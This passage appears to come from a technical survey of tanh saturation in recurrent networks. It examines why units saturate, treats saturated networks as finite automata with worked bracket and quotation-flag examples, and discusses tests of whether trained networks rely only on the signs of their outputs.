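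These figures are not comparable with the share of units beyond a threshold, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length and can stay high when its entries differ in magnitude. A tanh layer with half its outputs at ±0.5 and half at ±1 has a similarity of 0.95 to its own sign vector, and a layer whose outputs spread evenly between -1 and 1 has a similarity of 0.87. A recurrent network could therefore score 0.9 even if most of its units took intermediate values.

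The argument may also not carry over to recurrent networks. It requires the recurrent weights to grow along with the other weights, but a language model can make its predictions more confident by enlarging only the output matrix. Saturation also slows further saturation, because the gradient for a unit's incoming weights contains the factor 1 - h². At a pre-activation of 3, that factor is about 0.01, so under plain gradient descent those weights nearly stop changing while others continue to grow. Optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient, such as Adam, weaken this effect.

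Merrill acknowledges that the norm will converge if step sizes decay exponentially, and recurrent language models have used learning rate schedules of roughly this kind. *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs* (Merity, McCann and Socher, 2017) starts the learning rate at 20 and divides it by four whenever validation perplexity fails to improve. If training spent the same number of steps at each learning rate, and step lengths scaled with the learning rate, all the later stages together would add only a fifteenth as much to the squared norm as the first.

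Weight decay opposes growth by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers for one pass through WikiText-2 with the AdamW optimizer and a range of decay settings. Strong decay prevented growth. They place the threshold for this effect between 0.001 and 0.01, but conclude that growth is still probable at 0.01, a common default.

One pass through the data is also too short to show whether weight decay stops the norm from growing. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction k and adds a movement of length s at right angles to them, the norm levels off near s/√(2k) after roughly 1/(2k) steps. With the usual defaults of 0.01 for weight decay and 0.001 for the learning rate, k is 0.00001 and levelling off takes about 50,000 steps. One pass through WikiText-2 in batches of 16 is probably only a few thousand steps. The norm therefore keeps growing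 under ordinary weight decay early in training, but it should level off in a long enough run. Whether it levels off high enough for tanh units to saturate depends on the settings.

No one appears to have tracked weight norms and tanh saturation together in a recurrent language model. Wu and colleagues' histogram implies that pre-activations became much larger than their tiny starting values, but this could have happened without an increase in the weight norm if the weights aligned with common patterns in the hidden state. The same study's multiplicative network is also hard to explain by uniform weight growth. Its pre-activations contain a product of two weighted sums, so uniform growth should have saturated it faster than the plain network, yet its outputs stayed near 0.

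### Noise

The third explanation is that saturation reduces the effect of noise. The slope of tanh is small where a unit is saturated, so noise in the unit's input changes its output less than it would in the middle of the range. When the rest of the network depends on a steady output from a noisy unit, training can lower the loss by pushing that unit toward saturation.

*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* tests this by adding noise to an Elman network:

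h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + ξ_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + b)

The entries of ξ_t are drawn afresh at every step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in most of the experiments, standard deviation 1. Each entry multiplies the unit's own previous output, which is equivalent to adding random noise to the unit's self-weight. A unit whose previous output was 0 therefore receives no noise. This matters because training also included an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes units the network doesn't need towards zero. With ordinary additive noise, such a unit would face pressure from both the noise and the penalty.

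With noise of this size, a unit needs a pre-activation far from zero to hold a bit reliably. If a unit near +1 would have a pre-activation of 3 without the noise, its sign changes with a probability of 0.13% at each step. Over 100 steps, about the length of the longest training strings, the chance of at least one flip is 13%. At a pre-activation of 4, the chance over 100 steps falls to 0.3%. The unit therefore needs an output of about 0.999, well beyond a saturation threshold of 0.9.

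The networks had 20 recurrent units and learned addition in bases 2 and 4, as well as nine regular languages (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize). One of the languages, Tomita 3, excludes strings in which an odd-length run of a's precedes an odd-length run of b's. Histograms of two typical units show outputs across the whole range from -1 to 1 without noise, but only at the extremes with noise.

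Training left most units inactive. In the network for Tomita 3, four of the 20 units switched between values close to -1 and +1, and the other 16 stayed near 0. Four binary units allow 16 patterns, but only eight occurred, and each formed a tight cluster of hidden states. The network for base-4 addition used six units and 14 of the 64 possible patterns. These hidden states were binary only in their active units, so measuring saturation across all 20 units of the Tomita 3 network would give just 20%.

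The clusters were stable over very long inputs. For each problem, *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* reports tests of 20 trained networks on 100 strings of a million symbols, ten thousand times longer than any training string. The noise-trained networks made no errors. An LSTM began to fail on Tomita 3 after about 300,000 symbols. It failed much earlier on strings that must start with b and end with a, which require the network to remember whether the first symbol was b. The latching calculation predicts this, since a latch corrects small errors at every step and an LSTM cell lets them persist. But the plotted comparison changes both the architecture and the noise, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

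A second test moved the hidden state away from its cluster with random perturbations of size 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 and followed it for five steps. For every starting cluster and every five-step input string, the spread of the states fell almost to zero within a few steps. This is also expected from the slope of tanh. A unit at ±1 needs a change of more than 1 to cross zero, five times the largest perturbation size, so these trials hardly ever tested what happens when a bit flips.

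A companion study, *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), comes closer to language modelling. Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained Elman networks to predict the next symbol in arithmetic expressions with up to five levels of parentheses. They then had the networks generate 50,000 symbols and measured the percentage of expressions that were correctly formed.

| Units | No noise, no L1 penalty | Noise only | L1 penalty only | Both |
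|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.5 | 91.8 | 85.6 | 80.7 |
| 20 | 79.0 | 89.9 | 88.2 | 82.8 |
| 30 | 41.7 | 51.2 | 87.4 | 60.7 |

Noise improved the network's predictions when there was no penalty on the weights and worsened them when there was one. Without the penalty, results varied widely between repetitions, with standard deviations from about 7 to 25 points, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández did not search systematically for good settings. Noise evidently doesn't always improve predictions, even for a language simple enough to suit a binary state.

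The noise experiments are also relevant to the other two explanations, the need to remember and the length of training. The networks trained without noise learned to solve similar tasks over 500 passes through the training data, yet the typical unit shown still used its whole range, so neither factor had pushed it to the extremes. The L1 penalty will have restrained weight growth, and a single histogram can't represent every unit, but this is the only case here in which researchers removed a proposed cause of saturation and the saturation went away.

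The noise explanation is incomplete for natural text, because ordinary training of a recurrent language model adds no noise to the pre-activations. The text itself might act as noise, since a unit that tracks quotation marks receives erratic input from all the other characters. In that case, the noise explanation becomes a version of the latching one.

Dropout, a common technique that sets random units to zero during training, is a less suitable substitute because it acts on a unit's output after tanh, where saturation can't protect the value. Merity and colleagues warn that naive dropout on recurrent connections makes it almost impossible to retain information over long periods. Dropout could still push units toward their extremes, since the zeroed outputs add noise to the pre-activations of the units that receive them, but this is a conjecture.

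The three explanations have uneven support from natural text. Latching has some support, mainly from the forget gates of LSTMs, but there is also a negative result for plain networks. Weight growth has good support, but only in transformers. The noise explanation has the cleanest experiments, but they all use artificial languages and arithmetic.

### Forces that hold units back

Several measures that discourage saturation improve a language model's predictions, which suggests that saturation doesn't help the model. However, some of these measures discourage saturation less than they seem to.

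Merity and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss. Activation regularization grows with the length of the output vector h_t, so it is largest when every unit is at ±1. Temporal activation regularization grows with the length of the change from h_t to h_{t+1}. A saturated unit therefore adds to the first penalty at every step, but to the second only when it flips.

On the Penn Treebank, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units had a validation perplexity of 78.4 with neither penalty, 73.0 with only the activation penalty, and 74.1 with only the temporal penalty.

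| Network | Text | Perplexity without penalties | Perplexity with both | Gain in bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 650 units per layer | Penn Treebank | 74.8 | 68.9 | 0.12 |
| LSTM, 950 units per layer | Penn Treebank | 72.2 | 66.9 | 0.11 |
| LSTM, 1,500 units per layer | Penn Treebank | 68.3 | 65.4 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, 650 units per layer | WikiText-2 | 84.9 | 81.8 | 0.05 |
| GRU, 650 units per layer | Penn Treebank | 83.3 | 81.1 | 0.04 |
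| tanh network, 650 units per layer | Penn Treebank | 667.5 | 227.8 | 1.55 |

The tanh network has by far the largest gain, but that gain is the hardest to interpret. Merity and colleagues used the penalty strengths they had tuned for the LSTM, and without the penalties the network barely trained. Even with the penalties, its perplexity was nearly twice that of the plain network of Ming and colleagues on the same corpus. Merity and colleagues suggest that the temporal penalty helped by pushing the recurrent matrix towards one that copies the old state forward, but they did not test the two penalties separately on this network. If they are right, the gain came from better retention and is little evidence about saturation.

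The LSTM results are more reliable, and they show that a language model can predict better when training penalizes large outputs. However, both penalties apply only to the output of the last layer, not to the cell states. An LSTM can reduce its outputs by partly closing its output gates, without changing what the cells store. Merity and colleagues also did not measure how many units were saturated before and after adding the penalties.

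*Regularizing RNNs by Stabilizing Activations* (Krueger and Memisevic, 2015) used a similar-sounding penalty with a different effect. It penalized the squared difference between the lengths of successive hidden states, which improved character-level language modelling. A fully saturated state of d units always has a length of about √d, whatever the signs of its units, so the penalty is almost zero when the units stay saturated. The result is evidence for keeping the length of the hidden state steady, which a binary state does automatically.

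Changing the update rule can be more effective than a penalty, as the multiplicative network of Wu and colleagues demonstrated by predicting better with most of its outputs near 0. Nguyen-Duy, Pham and Nguyen (2023), in *Adaptive-Saturated RNN*, let training decide how strongly units saturate. Their starting point is the function

f(x) = tanh(ax)/a

which is ordinary tanh when a is 1 and approaches a straight line as a goes to 0. At a = 0.1, an input of 3 gives an output of 2.91 and a slope of 0.92, where tanh would have a slope of 0.01. The full network replaces a with a trainable matrix, so that different directions in the hidden state can saturate to different degrees, and keeps the recurrent matrix orthogonal, which means that multiplying by it never changes a vector's length.

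On Penn Treebank characters, this network had a test loss of 1.46 bits per character with 150-step training sequences and 1.49 with 300-step ones. An LSTM did better, at 1.41 and 1.43, while the best purely orthogonal network reached 1.49 and 1.52. The comparison also lists an "RNN" at 2.89 bits, but that network used an activation function other than tanh, so the gap can't measure what adaptive saturation adds to an Elman network.

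The starting values that Nguyen-Duy and colleagues chose for each task are more informative. For a task that requires copying symbols after a long delay, the scaling factors, which correspond to *a*, began at 0.00002, making the network almost linear. For text with 150-step sequences, they began between 0.8 and 3, so most units saturated more readily than ordinary tanh units. They explain that larger values prevent exploding gradients, but they do not report the factors' values after training.

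## The hidden state as a string of bits

A network whose tanh outputs were always exactly -1 or 1 would be a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them according to the symbol it reads. Trained networks never reach those values, but almost every Elman network would approach a particular automaton if all its weights were scaled up together. For a small network, one can write that automaton down by hand.

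### The saturated limit

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights and biases θ on an input x. The saturated limit of the network is

lim f(x; rθ) as r → ∞

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) introduced this limit to study which patterns different networks can recognize, and originally called the result an asymptotic network. In a later survey, Merrill explains that he switched to "saturated" because "asymptotic" could be confused with the notation for growth rates, and because Karpathy and colleagues had already used "saturated" in a similar sense.

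Multiplying the weights by r changes a unit's output from tanh(a) to tanh(ra). If a is 0.5, the output is 0.46 when r is 1, 0.964 when r is 4 and 0.9999 when r is 10. In a recurrent network the old outputs change as well, but the argument works one step at a time. The first hidden state approaches a vector of signs, so the second set of pre-activations approaches r times a fixed set of sums, the second hidden state approaches signs too, and so on through the text. In the limit, unit i follows the rule

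s_{t,i} = +1 if Σ_j U_ij s_{t-1,j} + W_ix + b_i > 0, and -1 if the sum is below 0

where W_ix is the unit's input weight for the current symbol x. If the sum is exactly 0, the outcome depends on how fast the other units approach their extremes, and there may be no limit at all. Merrill leaves such cases out.

To get a usable language model, one has to scale the recurrent layer by r but not the output matrix. If r also multiplies the output matrix, softmax puts all the probability on the symbol with the highest score, and the loss becomes infinite whenever a different symbol comes next.

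### From threshold functions to an automaton

The rule above is a threshold function, which takes one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some threshold. The current symbol contributes only the number W_ix, which can raise or lower the threshold but can't change the weights on the old bits.

The first unit of the toy network described earlier has recurrent weights of 1.5, -1.2 and 0.5, a bias of -0.05, and input weights of 0.4 for one character and -5.5 for the quotation mark. In the limit, the character with weight 0.4 turns the unit on if the first old bit is +1, or if the second is -1 and the third is +1, which covers five of the eight possible sign vectors. The quotation mark turns the unit off whatever the old bits are, because the recurrent weights can contribute at most 3.2.

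We can write down the automaton for a network of N units by listing the 2^N sign vectors and computing the new signs for each vector and symbol. Each result is one transition, so three units and 87 characters give 8 states and 696 transitions. If the network starts from a vector that isn't a string of signs, such as all zeros, that vector is an extra state, which is why *Recurrent neural networks* counts 2^N + 1 states in a similar construction. A network of 600 units has about 4 × 10^180 sign vectors, too many to list, but any text visits only a tiny fraction of them.

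### A flag for brackets

A single unit can remember whether the text is inside brackets:

h_t = tanh(4h_{t-1} + 8 open - 8 close)

Here "open" is 1 if the current character is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and "close" is defined the same way for a closing bracket. The table gives the pre-activation in the saturated limit, followed by the new bit.

| Current character | Old bit -1 | Old bit +1 |
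|---|---|---|
| opening bracket | 4, so +1 | 12, so +1 |
| closing bracket | -12, so -1 | -4, so -1 |
| anything else | -4, so -1 | 4, so +1 |

An opening bracket sets the bit, a closing bracket clears it, and every other character leaves it unchanged. The unit is a latch with a self-weight of 4. With an ordinary tanh and a starting value of -1, the absolute value of its output never falls below 0.999, so the unit behaves almost exactly as it would in the saturated limit.

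The flag does not count how many brackets are open. In "f(g(x), y)", the first closing bracket clears the flag even though y is still inside the outer pair. Tracking nested brackets takes more memory, and the amount depends on the maximum depth allowed.

### A flag for quotations

Straight quotation marks are harder because the same character opens and closes a quotation. The flag has to flip whenever the mark appears and keep its value otherwise. Its new value is an exclusive-or, which is true if the text was already inside a quotation or the current character is a quotation mark, but not both.

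No single Elman unit can track whether the text is inside a quotation. Suppose the unit's value is higher inside a quotation than outside. An ordinary character must keep the two values in the same order, while a quotation mark must swap them. But tanh always increases with its input, so whether an update keeps or swaps the order depends only on the sign of the self-weight, which is the same for every character. This argument applies to both the step function and ordinary tanh, so graded outputs don't help.

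Two units are enough. It is simplest to let them take the values 0 and 1, with step(z) equal to 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise:

a = step(quote - a - b - 0.5)

b = step(a + b - quote - 0.5)

The values of a and b on the right are those from the previous step.

| Old a, b | Meaning | After a quotation mark | After any other character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | outside | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | at the opening mark | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
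| 0, 1 | further inside | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Unit a turns on when the network was outside a quotation and reads a quotation mark. Unit b turns on when the network was inside a quotation and reads anything else. Each condition is a threshold function. The text is inside a quotation when either unit is on, and since they are never on together, the sum a + b is enough to determine whether it is. Both update rules use this sum, and the output matrix can use it by giving a and b equal weights.

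*Recurrent neural networks* frames the same problem as parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and explains why the solution works in general. Exclusive-or needs two layers of units. Because the second layer only adds up the first layer's outputs, the network can merge that addition into the next step's weights.

The network therefore represents "inside a quotation" with a small distributed code, since neither unit encodes it alone. In this network, b comes close because it differs from the full answer only at the opening mark. Someone looking for a single quotation unit would find that b is right at 229 of the characters in a 230-character quotation.

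An Elman network needs two units to toggle because each unit adds its inputs. In the multiplicative network of Wu and colleagues, one unit is enough. With the update h_t = tanh(w_x h_{t-1}), where w_x is -2 for a quotation mark and 2 for any other character, each quotation mark reverses the sign of the unit's state and other characters preserve it.

The two flags are also examples of the two basic kinds of automaton. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) uses Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that a cascade of simple parts can simulate any finite automaton. One kind of part is the flip-flop, which can set a bit, clear it or leave it alone, as the bracket flag does. The other kind only rearranges its states and never merges them, and its smallest example is a bit that toggles.

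### Memory that grows with the text

Merrill measures a network's memory by the number of different values its state can take in the saturated limit after n symbols. The state of an Elman network with k units can take at most 2^k values, no matter how long the text is. In a GRU, an update gate of 0 or 1 either keeps a unit's old value or replaces it with -1 or 1. A unit that starts at 0 can therefore take at most three values, and a state of k such units can take at most 3^k.

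The LSTM's cell state behaves differently. With all gates at 0 or 1 and the candidate at -1 or 1, each cell follows

c_t = a c_{t-1} + b

The factor a is either 1, which keeps the old value, or 0, which erases it. The term b then adds 1, 0 or -1 to the cell. Each step can extend the range by one at either end, so after n symbols a cell has up to 2n + 1 possible values.

| Network in the saturated limit | Possible values per unit after n symbols | Bits of memory |
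|---|---|---|
| Elman network | 2 | constant |
| GRU | 3 | constant |
| LSTM (cell state) | up to 2n + 1 | grows as log n |

Merrill proves that the saturated Elman network and GRU recognize exactly the regular languages. A saturated LSTM can also recognize some languages that require counting, such as a^n b^n (n a's followed by n b's). But its logarithmic memory is too small to hold an arbitrary string, so it can't check whether the second half of a long string is the reverse of the first.

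Merrill and colleagues give an LSTM cell that counts up on one symbol and down on another. If the symbols are brackets, the cell tracks nesting depth. Its forget and output gates stay at 1, and the rest of the update is

i_t = σ(r(10h_{t-1} - 2 close + 1))

g_t = tanh(r(open - close))

c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t g_t

h_t = tanh(c_t)

For large r, an opening bracket adds 1 to the cell and a closing bracket subtracts 1. At depth zero, h_{t-1} is 0, so a closing bracket makes the input gate's pre-activation -r. This shuts the gate, so an unmatched closing bracket leaves the cell unchanged. At depth 1 or more, h_{t-1} is at least 0.76 and the gate stays open.

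The gate lets the cell respond to its own count, and Merrill and colleagues prove that this allows the LSTM to compute functions that no weighted automaton can. A weighted automaton computes a number for each string by multiplying the weights along every path through its states and adding up the products. Weighted automata can compute whatever the saturated Elman network, the saturated GRU and the quasi-recurrent network can. The quasi-recurrent network is a simplified LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few symbols, so it can count but can't check whether its count has reached zero.

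Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, reached a similar division without taking the saturated limit, assuming only that the network stores numbers with finite precision and performs one update per symbol. A tanh unit could count by moving up a little at each symbol, but its range is bounded, so it eventually runs out of distinguishable values. A GRU has the same problem and would also have to hold its gates at precise intermediate values. The LSTM counts with its gates at their extremes, which Weiss and colleagues argue is easier to learn and maintain.

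Their experiments support this. They trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, to recognize a^n b^n for n up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 256. Beyond that, it began to reject correct strings and accept strings with one b too many. The GRU accepted strings with an extra b when n was above 38, well within the training range. On 1,000 random test strings with n below about 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

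Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's errors to gates that are not fully saturated, so the cell might go up by 0.99 at each a but down by only 0.98 at each b. Even a mismatch of 0.002 would add up to half a count by n = 256. Unlike a latch, a counter can't correct such errors, because any value it holds might be a legitimate count.

### Language models as probabilistic automata

The results so far are about accepting or rejecting strings, but a language model assigns them probabilities. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, by Svete and Cotterell, proves that Elman language models with step functions are equivalent to deterministic probabilistic finite automata. In such an automaton, each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol, and the current state and the symbol together determine the next state.

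A network can be converted directly to an automaton by making each sign vector a state and using the network's predictions from that vector as the state's probabilities. The reverse construction uses one unit for every pair of a state and a symbol. Exactly one unit is on at a time, and it records the current state and the symbol that led there. At the next step, the recurrent weights mark every state that can follow the current one, the input weights mark every state that the new symbol can lead to, and the threshold turns on the one unit that both mark. To allow probabilities of exactly zero, which softmax never gives, Svete and Cotterell use sparsemax as the output function.

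This construction is very wasteful compared with a binary code. An automaton with 1,000 states over 87 characters needs 87,000 units, although ten bits are enough to number the states. Svete and Cotterell show that this waste is unavoidable in general, because the number of units needed for an arbitrary automaton of this kind must grow in proportion to the number of states times the number of symbols.

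Much of the difficulty comes from the output matrix, which scores each symbol by adding up one weight per unit. Flipping a given bit therefore changes a symbol's score by the same amount, whatever the other bits are. Ten units have 1,024 possible states, but a symbol's scores across all of them depend on only ten weights and perhaps a bias. Suppose a closing quotation mark becomes much more likely after a full stop, but only inside a quotation. One bit for "inside a quotation" and one for "after a full stop" can't represent this, because their effects on the score add. The network needs another unit for the combination.

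Some automata have enough structure to need fewer units. For n-gram models, which predict each symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones, the required number of units grows only with the logarithm of the alphabet's size. But no Elman network with step functions can match certain probabilistic automata whose next state is random, because the network's current state and the symbol always determine its next state.

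### Why published results conflict

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, while Merrill showed that Elman networks are limited to finite automata. Nowak and colleagues argue that both results are correct and differ because they assume different arithmetic.

The Turing machine proof stores an unlimited stack of symbols in the digits of a single number, which requires unlimited precision. In one version, pushing a 0 onto the stack replaces the stored number g with g/4 + 1/4. Weiss and colleagues point out that a 32-bit number can hold only about 15 such pushes. The proof also lets the network keep computing after it has read the whole input, whereas a language model must predict after every symbol.

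A network of fixed size and finite precision has finitely many hidden states, so it can recognize only regular languages, whether or not its units are saturated. A 32-bit number between -1 and 1 has about two billion possible values, so even an unsaturated Elman network on a computer is a finite automaton. Saturation matters for an Elman network because the automaton has vastly fewer states in the saturated limit.

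Nowak and colleagues show that even the rounding rules can affect the function a network computes. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again, because the format has no room for the extra digit. So (1 + 2^24) - 2^24 gives 0, while 1 + (2^24 - 2^24) gives 1. Software that regroups a calculation to make it faster can therefore change that function.

They illustrate this with diagonal state-space models, a family of recurrent networks in which each unit is updated separately by h → αh + β, with α and β depending on the current symbol. If α is never negative and the arithmetic is floating-point, these networks can't solve parity, and so can't keep a quotation flag. Each update preserves the order of the possible values, and when such an update is repeated on a finite set, the value eventually stops changing, so it can't keep alternating. The same formula can solve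 parity with integers that wrap around to 0 after the largest value. The network adds 1 at each quotation mark, and the count's parity stays correct when it wraps.

These results show what some choice of weights can do. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show that gradient descent would find those weights.

### Where a finite network departs from its limit

The saturated limit depends only on the ratios between the weights, so a network and a copy with all its weights halved have the same limit. They can still behave very differently. With tanh units running from -1 to 1, the quotation flag becomes

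a_t = tanh(4 quote - 2a_{t-1} - 2b_{t-1} - 6)

b_t = tanh(2a_{t-1} + 2b_{t-1} - 4 quote + 2)

If both units start at -1, this network follows its limit through text of any length, with every output between 0.95 and 1 in absolute value. During a long quotation, a stays near -1 and b settles at 0.958, like the latch with a self-weight of 2 described earlier. If every weight and bias is halved and both units again start at -1, b gradually rises on text without quotation marks and turns positive at the tenth character, as if a quotation had begun.

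A simple condition guarantees that a network follows its limit. Suppose that each pre-activation in the limit, calculated with the network's actual weights, is at least m away from zero, and that the absolute recurrent weights into any unit add up to at most R. If the old outputs are within ε of ±1, they can shift a pre-activation by at most Rε. The new outputs therefore have the right signs and are also within ε of ±1, provided that

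tanh(m - Rε) ≥ 1 - ε

The full-strength quotation flag has m = 2 and R = 4, and ε = 0.06 satisfies the condition. No value of ε satisfies it when the weights are halved.

This condition is harder to meet in larger networks. For the 500-unit network considered earlier, R is about 100. If the outputs are 0.96, ε is 0.04, so every pre-activation in the limit would need a magnitude of at least 6. But an output of 0.96 comes from a pre-activation of only about 2. The guarantee therefore can't cover such a network, although the network may still follow its limit in practice.

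The limit and the actual unit also disagree after repeated small pushes. Suppose the bracket flag is on and each following character contributes -3 to its pre-activation. In the limit, the sum is 4 - 3 = 1 at every step, so the bit stays on forever. The actual unit goes to 0.76, then 0.04, then -0.99. Each push lowers its output, which leaves less to offset the next push. This can't happen in the limit, where the output stays at exactly 1.

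For networks that accept or reject strings, Merrill proves that finite weights can reproduce the limit on all strings up to any chosen length. Longer strings may need larger weights, as in an LSTM counter, where small errors add up.

A trained network can also use the graded values that the limit discards. Merrill trained Elman, GRU and LSTM language models with only two hidden units on strings of the form a^n b^n c, with n between 5 and 1,000, and tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200. To predict the c at the right moment, a model has to track how many b's remain. A saturated Elman network with two units has at most four states, so it can't do this.

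| Network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Elman network | 100.0% | 49.9% |
| GRU | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| LSTM | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Without noise, all three networks counted almost perfectly. Merrill then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the previous hidden state, or to the cell state in the LSTM. The Elman network and GRU lost the ability to count, although they still predicted every c correctly. A model that predicts c after every b would produce the same result, because it gets the a's and the final c right and nearly all the b's wrong.

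The first column appears to contradict Weiss and colleagues, whose GRU counted badly. Merrill suggests that the training task explains the difference, since his networks predicted every symbol while theirs learned only from whether a whole string was acceptable. In *Theory of Saturated Neural Networks*, his summary of this work, he concludes that the saturated limit may describe what networks can learn with regularization, including noise of this kind. Without such noise, a recurrent language model may well keep information in the magnitudes of its outputs, which the signs leave out.

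## Whether trained networks run on the signs alone

A language model could store information in the exact outputs of its tanh units even if a histogram of those outputs had tall peaks at -1 and +1. Outputs of 0.96 and 0.999 fall in the same peak, but they come from pre-activations of about 1.9 and 3.8. A large recurrent weight, or many small ones acting together, could amplify the difference between these outputs enough to change the model's prediction. Testing whether a network uses such differences requires removing them and checking how its predictions change.

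### Two sign-replacement tests

Suppose a network computes its output scores as V h_t + c, where V is the output matrix and c a vector of biases. The milder test replaces the hidden state with its sign vector only at this point. The scores become V s_t + c, while the recurrent layer continues to run on the original h_t. The harsher test also feeds the signs back into the network:

s_t = sign(W x_t + U s_{t-1} + b)

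This is the rule for the saturated limit, so the stricter test measures how well that limit predicts text when the output matrix keeps its original size. The result of each test is the change in loss on the same text, in bits per symbol.

In the milder test, an error affects one prediction and then disappears, because the next sign vector comes from an undisturbed hidden state. In the harsher test, an error can flip a sign at the next step, and that wrong sign affects every unit it feeds. The bracket flag from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose the network has just read an opening bracket, and each following character adds -3 to the flag's pre-activation.

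| Character after the bracket | Ordinary output | Signs at the readout only | Signs at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.76 | +1 | +1 |
| second | 0.04 | +1 | +1 |
| third | -0.99 | -1 | +1 |
| fourth | -1.00 | -1 | +1 |

Replacing the hidden state with its signs only at the readout still lets the flag switch off when the ordinary unit does, but replacing it at every step keeps the flag on. A network could therefore pass the readout-only test and fail the every-step test.

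Replacing the state with its signs could also lower the loss. For example, the quotation flag with halved weights drifts until it wrongly signals a quotation at the tenth character. Doing this replacement at every step would stop the drift, because the flag's pre-activations have the right signs whenever its previous state consists of exact signs.

The size of the replacement values matters too. If a unit's output is usually about ±0.7, replacing it with ±1 increases its contribution to the scores by over 40%, so the loss may rise even if the exact magnitudes carried no information. The change is proportionally larger for a unit whose output is usually near 0. A fairer test replaces each output with the unit's average output for that sign. Göring and colleagues prove that this average is the best estimate from the sign alone, as measured by squared error. One could also retrain the output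 matrix on the signs, but that would test whether the signs contain the necessary information, not whether the original network relies on them.

A brief search found no published result of either test on a recurrent language model. Shibata and colleagues came close by thresholding an LSTM's updates, but they did not run the network on the thresholded values. *Loss-aware Binarization of Deep Networks* (2016) describes character-level LSTMs with binary weights and activations, and *Effective Quantization Methods for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes word-level ones with 3-bit activations. These networks were trained at low precision, so they could adapt to it. They show that a language model can learn to work with coarse values, but not that an ordinary one ignores small differences between values.

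### Image classifiers that depend on signs

The most direct evidence comes from image classifiers, in which Göring and colleagues first tested whether the signs contain enough information to classify an image. For each test image, they took the sign vector of the last hidden layer, found the 15 training images whose sign vectors differed from it in the fewest places, and chose the most common label among them. In 540 wide, deep models, this method was about as accurate as the full network. In narrow or shallow networks, it did much worse.

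Göring and colleagues then used two interventions to test whether the networks use the signs. The first flips the signs of randomly chosen units in every hidden layer, keeps their magnitudes, and lets the errors spread through the later layers. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, with all four activation functions and in both types of network. They report that flipping 10% was enough in tanh feedforward networks.

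The second intervention first runs the network normally and records the sign of every unit. It then runs the network again on the same image, replacing the magnitudes with random numbers and forcing each layer's signs to match the recorded ones. With every magnitude random, a tanh feedforward network's accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 80% to 78%. Networks using ReLU, GELU or SiLU as the activation function lost between 32 and 36 percentage points. A ReLU unit outputs 0 whenever its pre-activation is negative, so a random magnitude there adds a signal that the original network never had. Residual networks, which also have connections that skip layers, kept 93–95% accuracy on another image collection with all four activation functions.

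Enforcing the recorded signs makes this a much milder test than it may seem. When every magnitude is random, the last hidden layer of a feedforward network consists of its recorded signs multiplied by fresh random numbers, whatever the earlier layers produced in the second run. Those signs were recorded in a run with all the magnitudes intact. Like the milder of the two tests above, the result therefore shows that the output layer works without the magnitudes, but not that the signs of one layer are enough to produce the signs of the next. Göring and colleagues note that the intervention doesn't test whether a network could recover its signs after losing its magnitudes.

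Comparing flipping 20% of the signs with replacing all the magnitudes is also unfair, because sign errors can compound from layer to layer, while enforcing the signs prevents magnitude errors from compounding.

Random magnitudes do little harm in a wide network because their effects average out. Each class score is a sum over the d units of the last layer. If the signs tend to favour the correct class, their combined effect grows in proportion to d, whereas the random variation in the magnitudes adds up only in proportion to √d. Göring and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They divide the lead that the signs alone give the predicted class by the typical size of what the magnitudes contribute, and call the smallest such ratio Z. The share of images on which the signs and the full network disagree is then at most

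(C - 1) × the average of 1/Z²

where C is the number of classes. For SiLU networks, Z was usually between 4 and 10. For tanh networks it was only about 0.5, which with ten classes would give a bound of 36, and a limit of 36 on a share that can't exceed 1 says nothing. For tanh, the evidence is therefore the intervention and not the theorem.

In a recurrent network, each sign vector has to lead to the next one, possibly for hundreds of steps. Enforcing the recorded signs does not test whether this happens. Applying the same intervention at every step of an Elman network would again test only the readout.

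Language modelling also requires more precise output probabilities than classification does. A classifier is right as long as the correct class has the highest score. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and it still has the highest score, accuracy doesn't change. The same fall in the probability of the correct symbol would raise a language model's loss on that symbol from 0.15 bits to 1 bit. Göring and colleagues leave language modelling to future work.

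### Clusters of hidden states

Even if the exact magnitudes matter, the hidden states might still fall into a limited number of groups that work like the states of an automaton. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, using 59 regular languages for which the true automaton is known. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, and Elman networks with tanh or ReLU, and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate.

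For each network, they ran about 2,000 strings through the network and the automaton together, which paired some 10,000 hidden states with their true automaton states. They then grouped the hidden states with several clustering methods that had no access to the true states. Their measure of a cluster's ambiguity is

-Σ p_q log p_q

where p_q is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to automaton state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states. A cluster that contains only one state scores 0. If the automaton has four states, a cluster split evenly between two of them scores 0.5.

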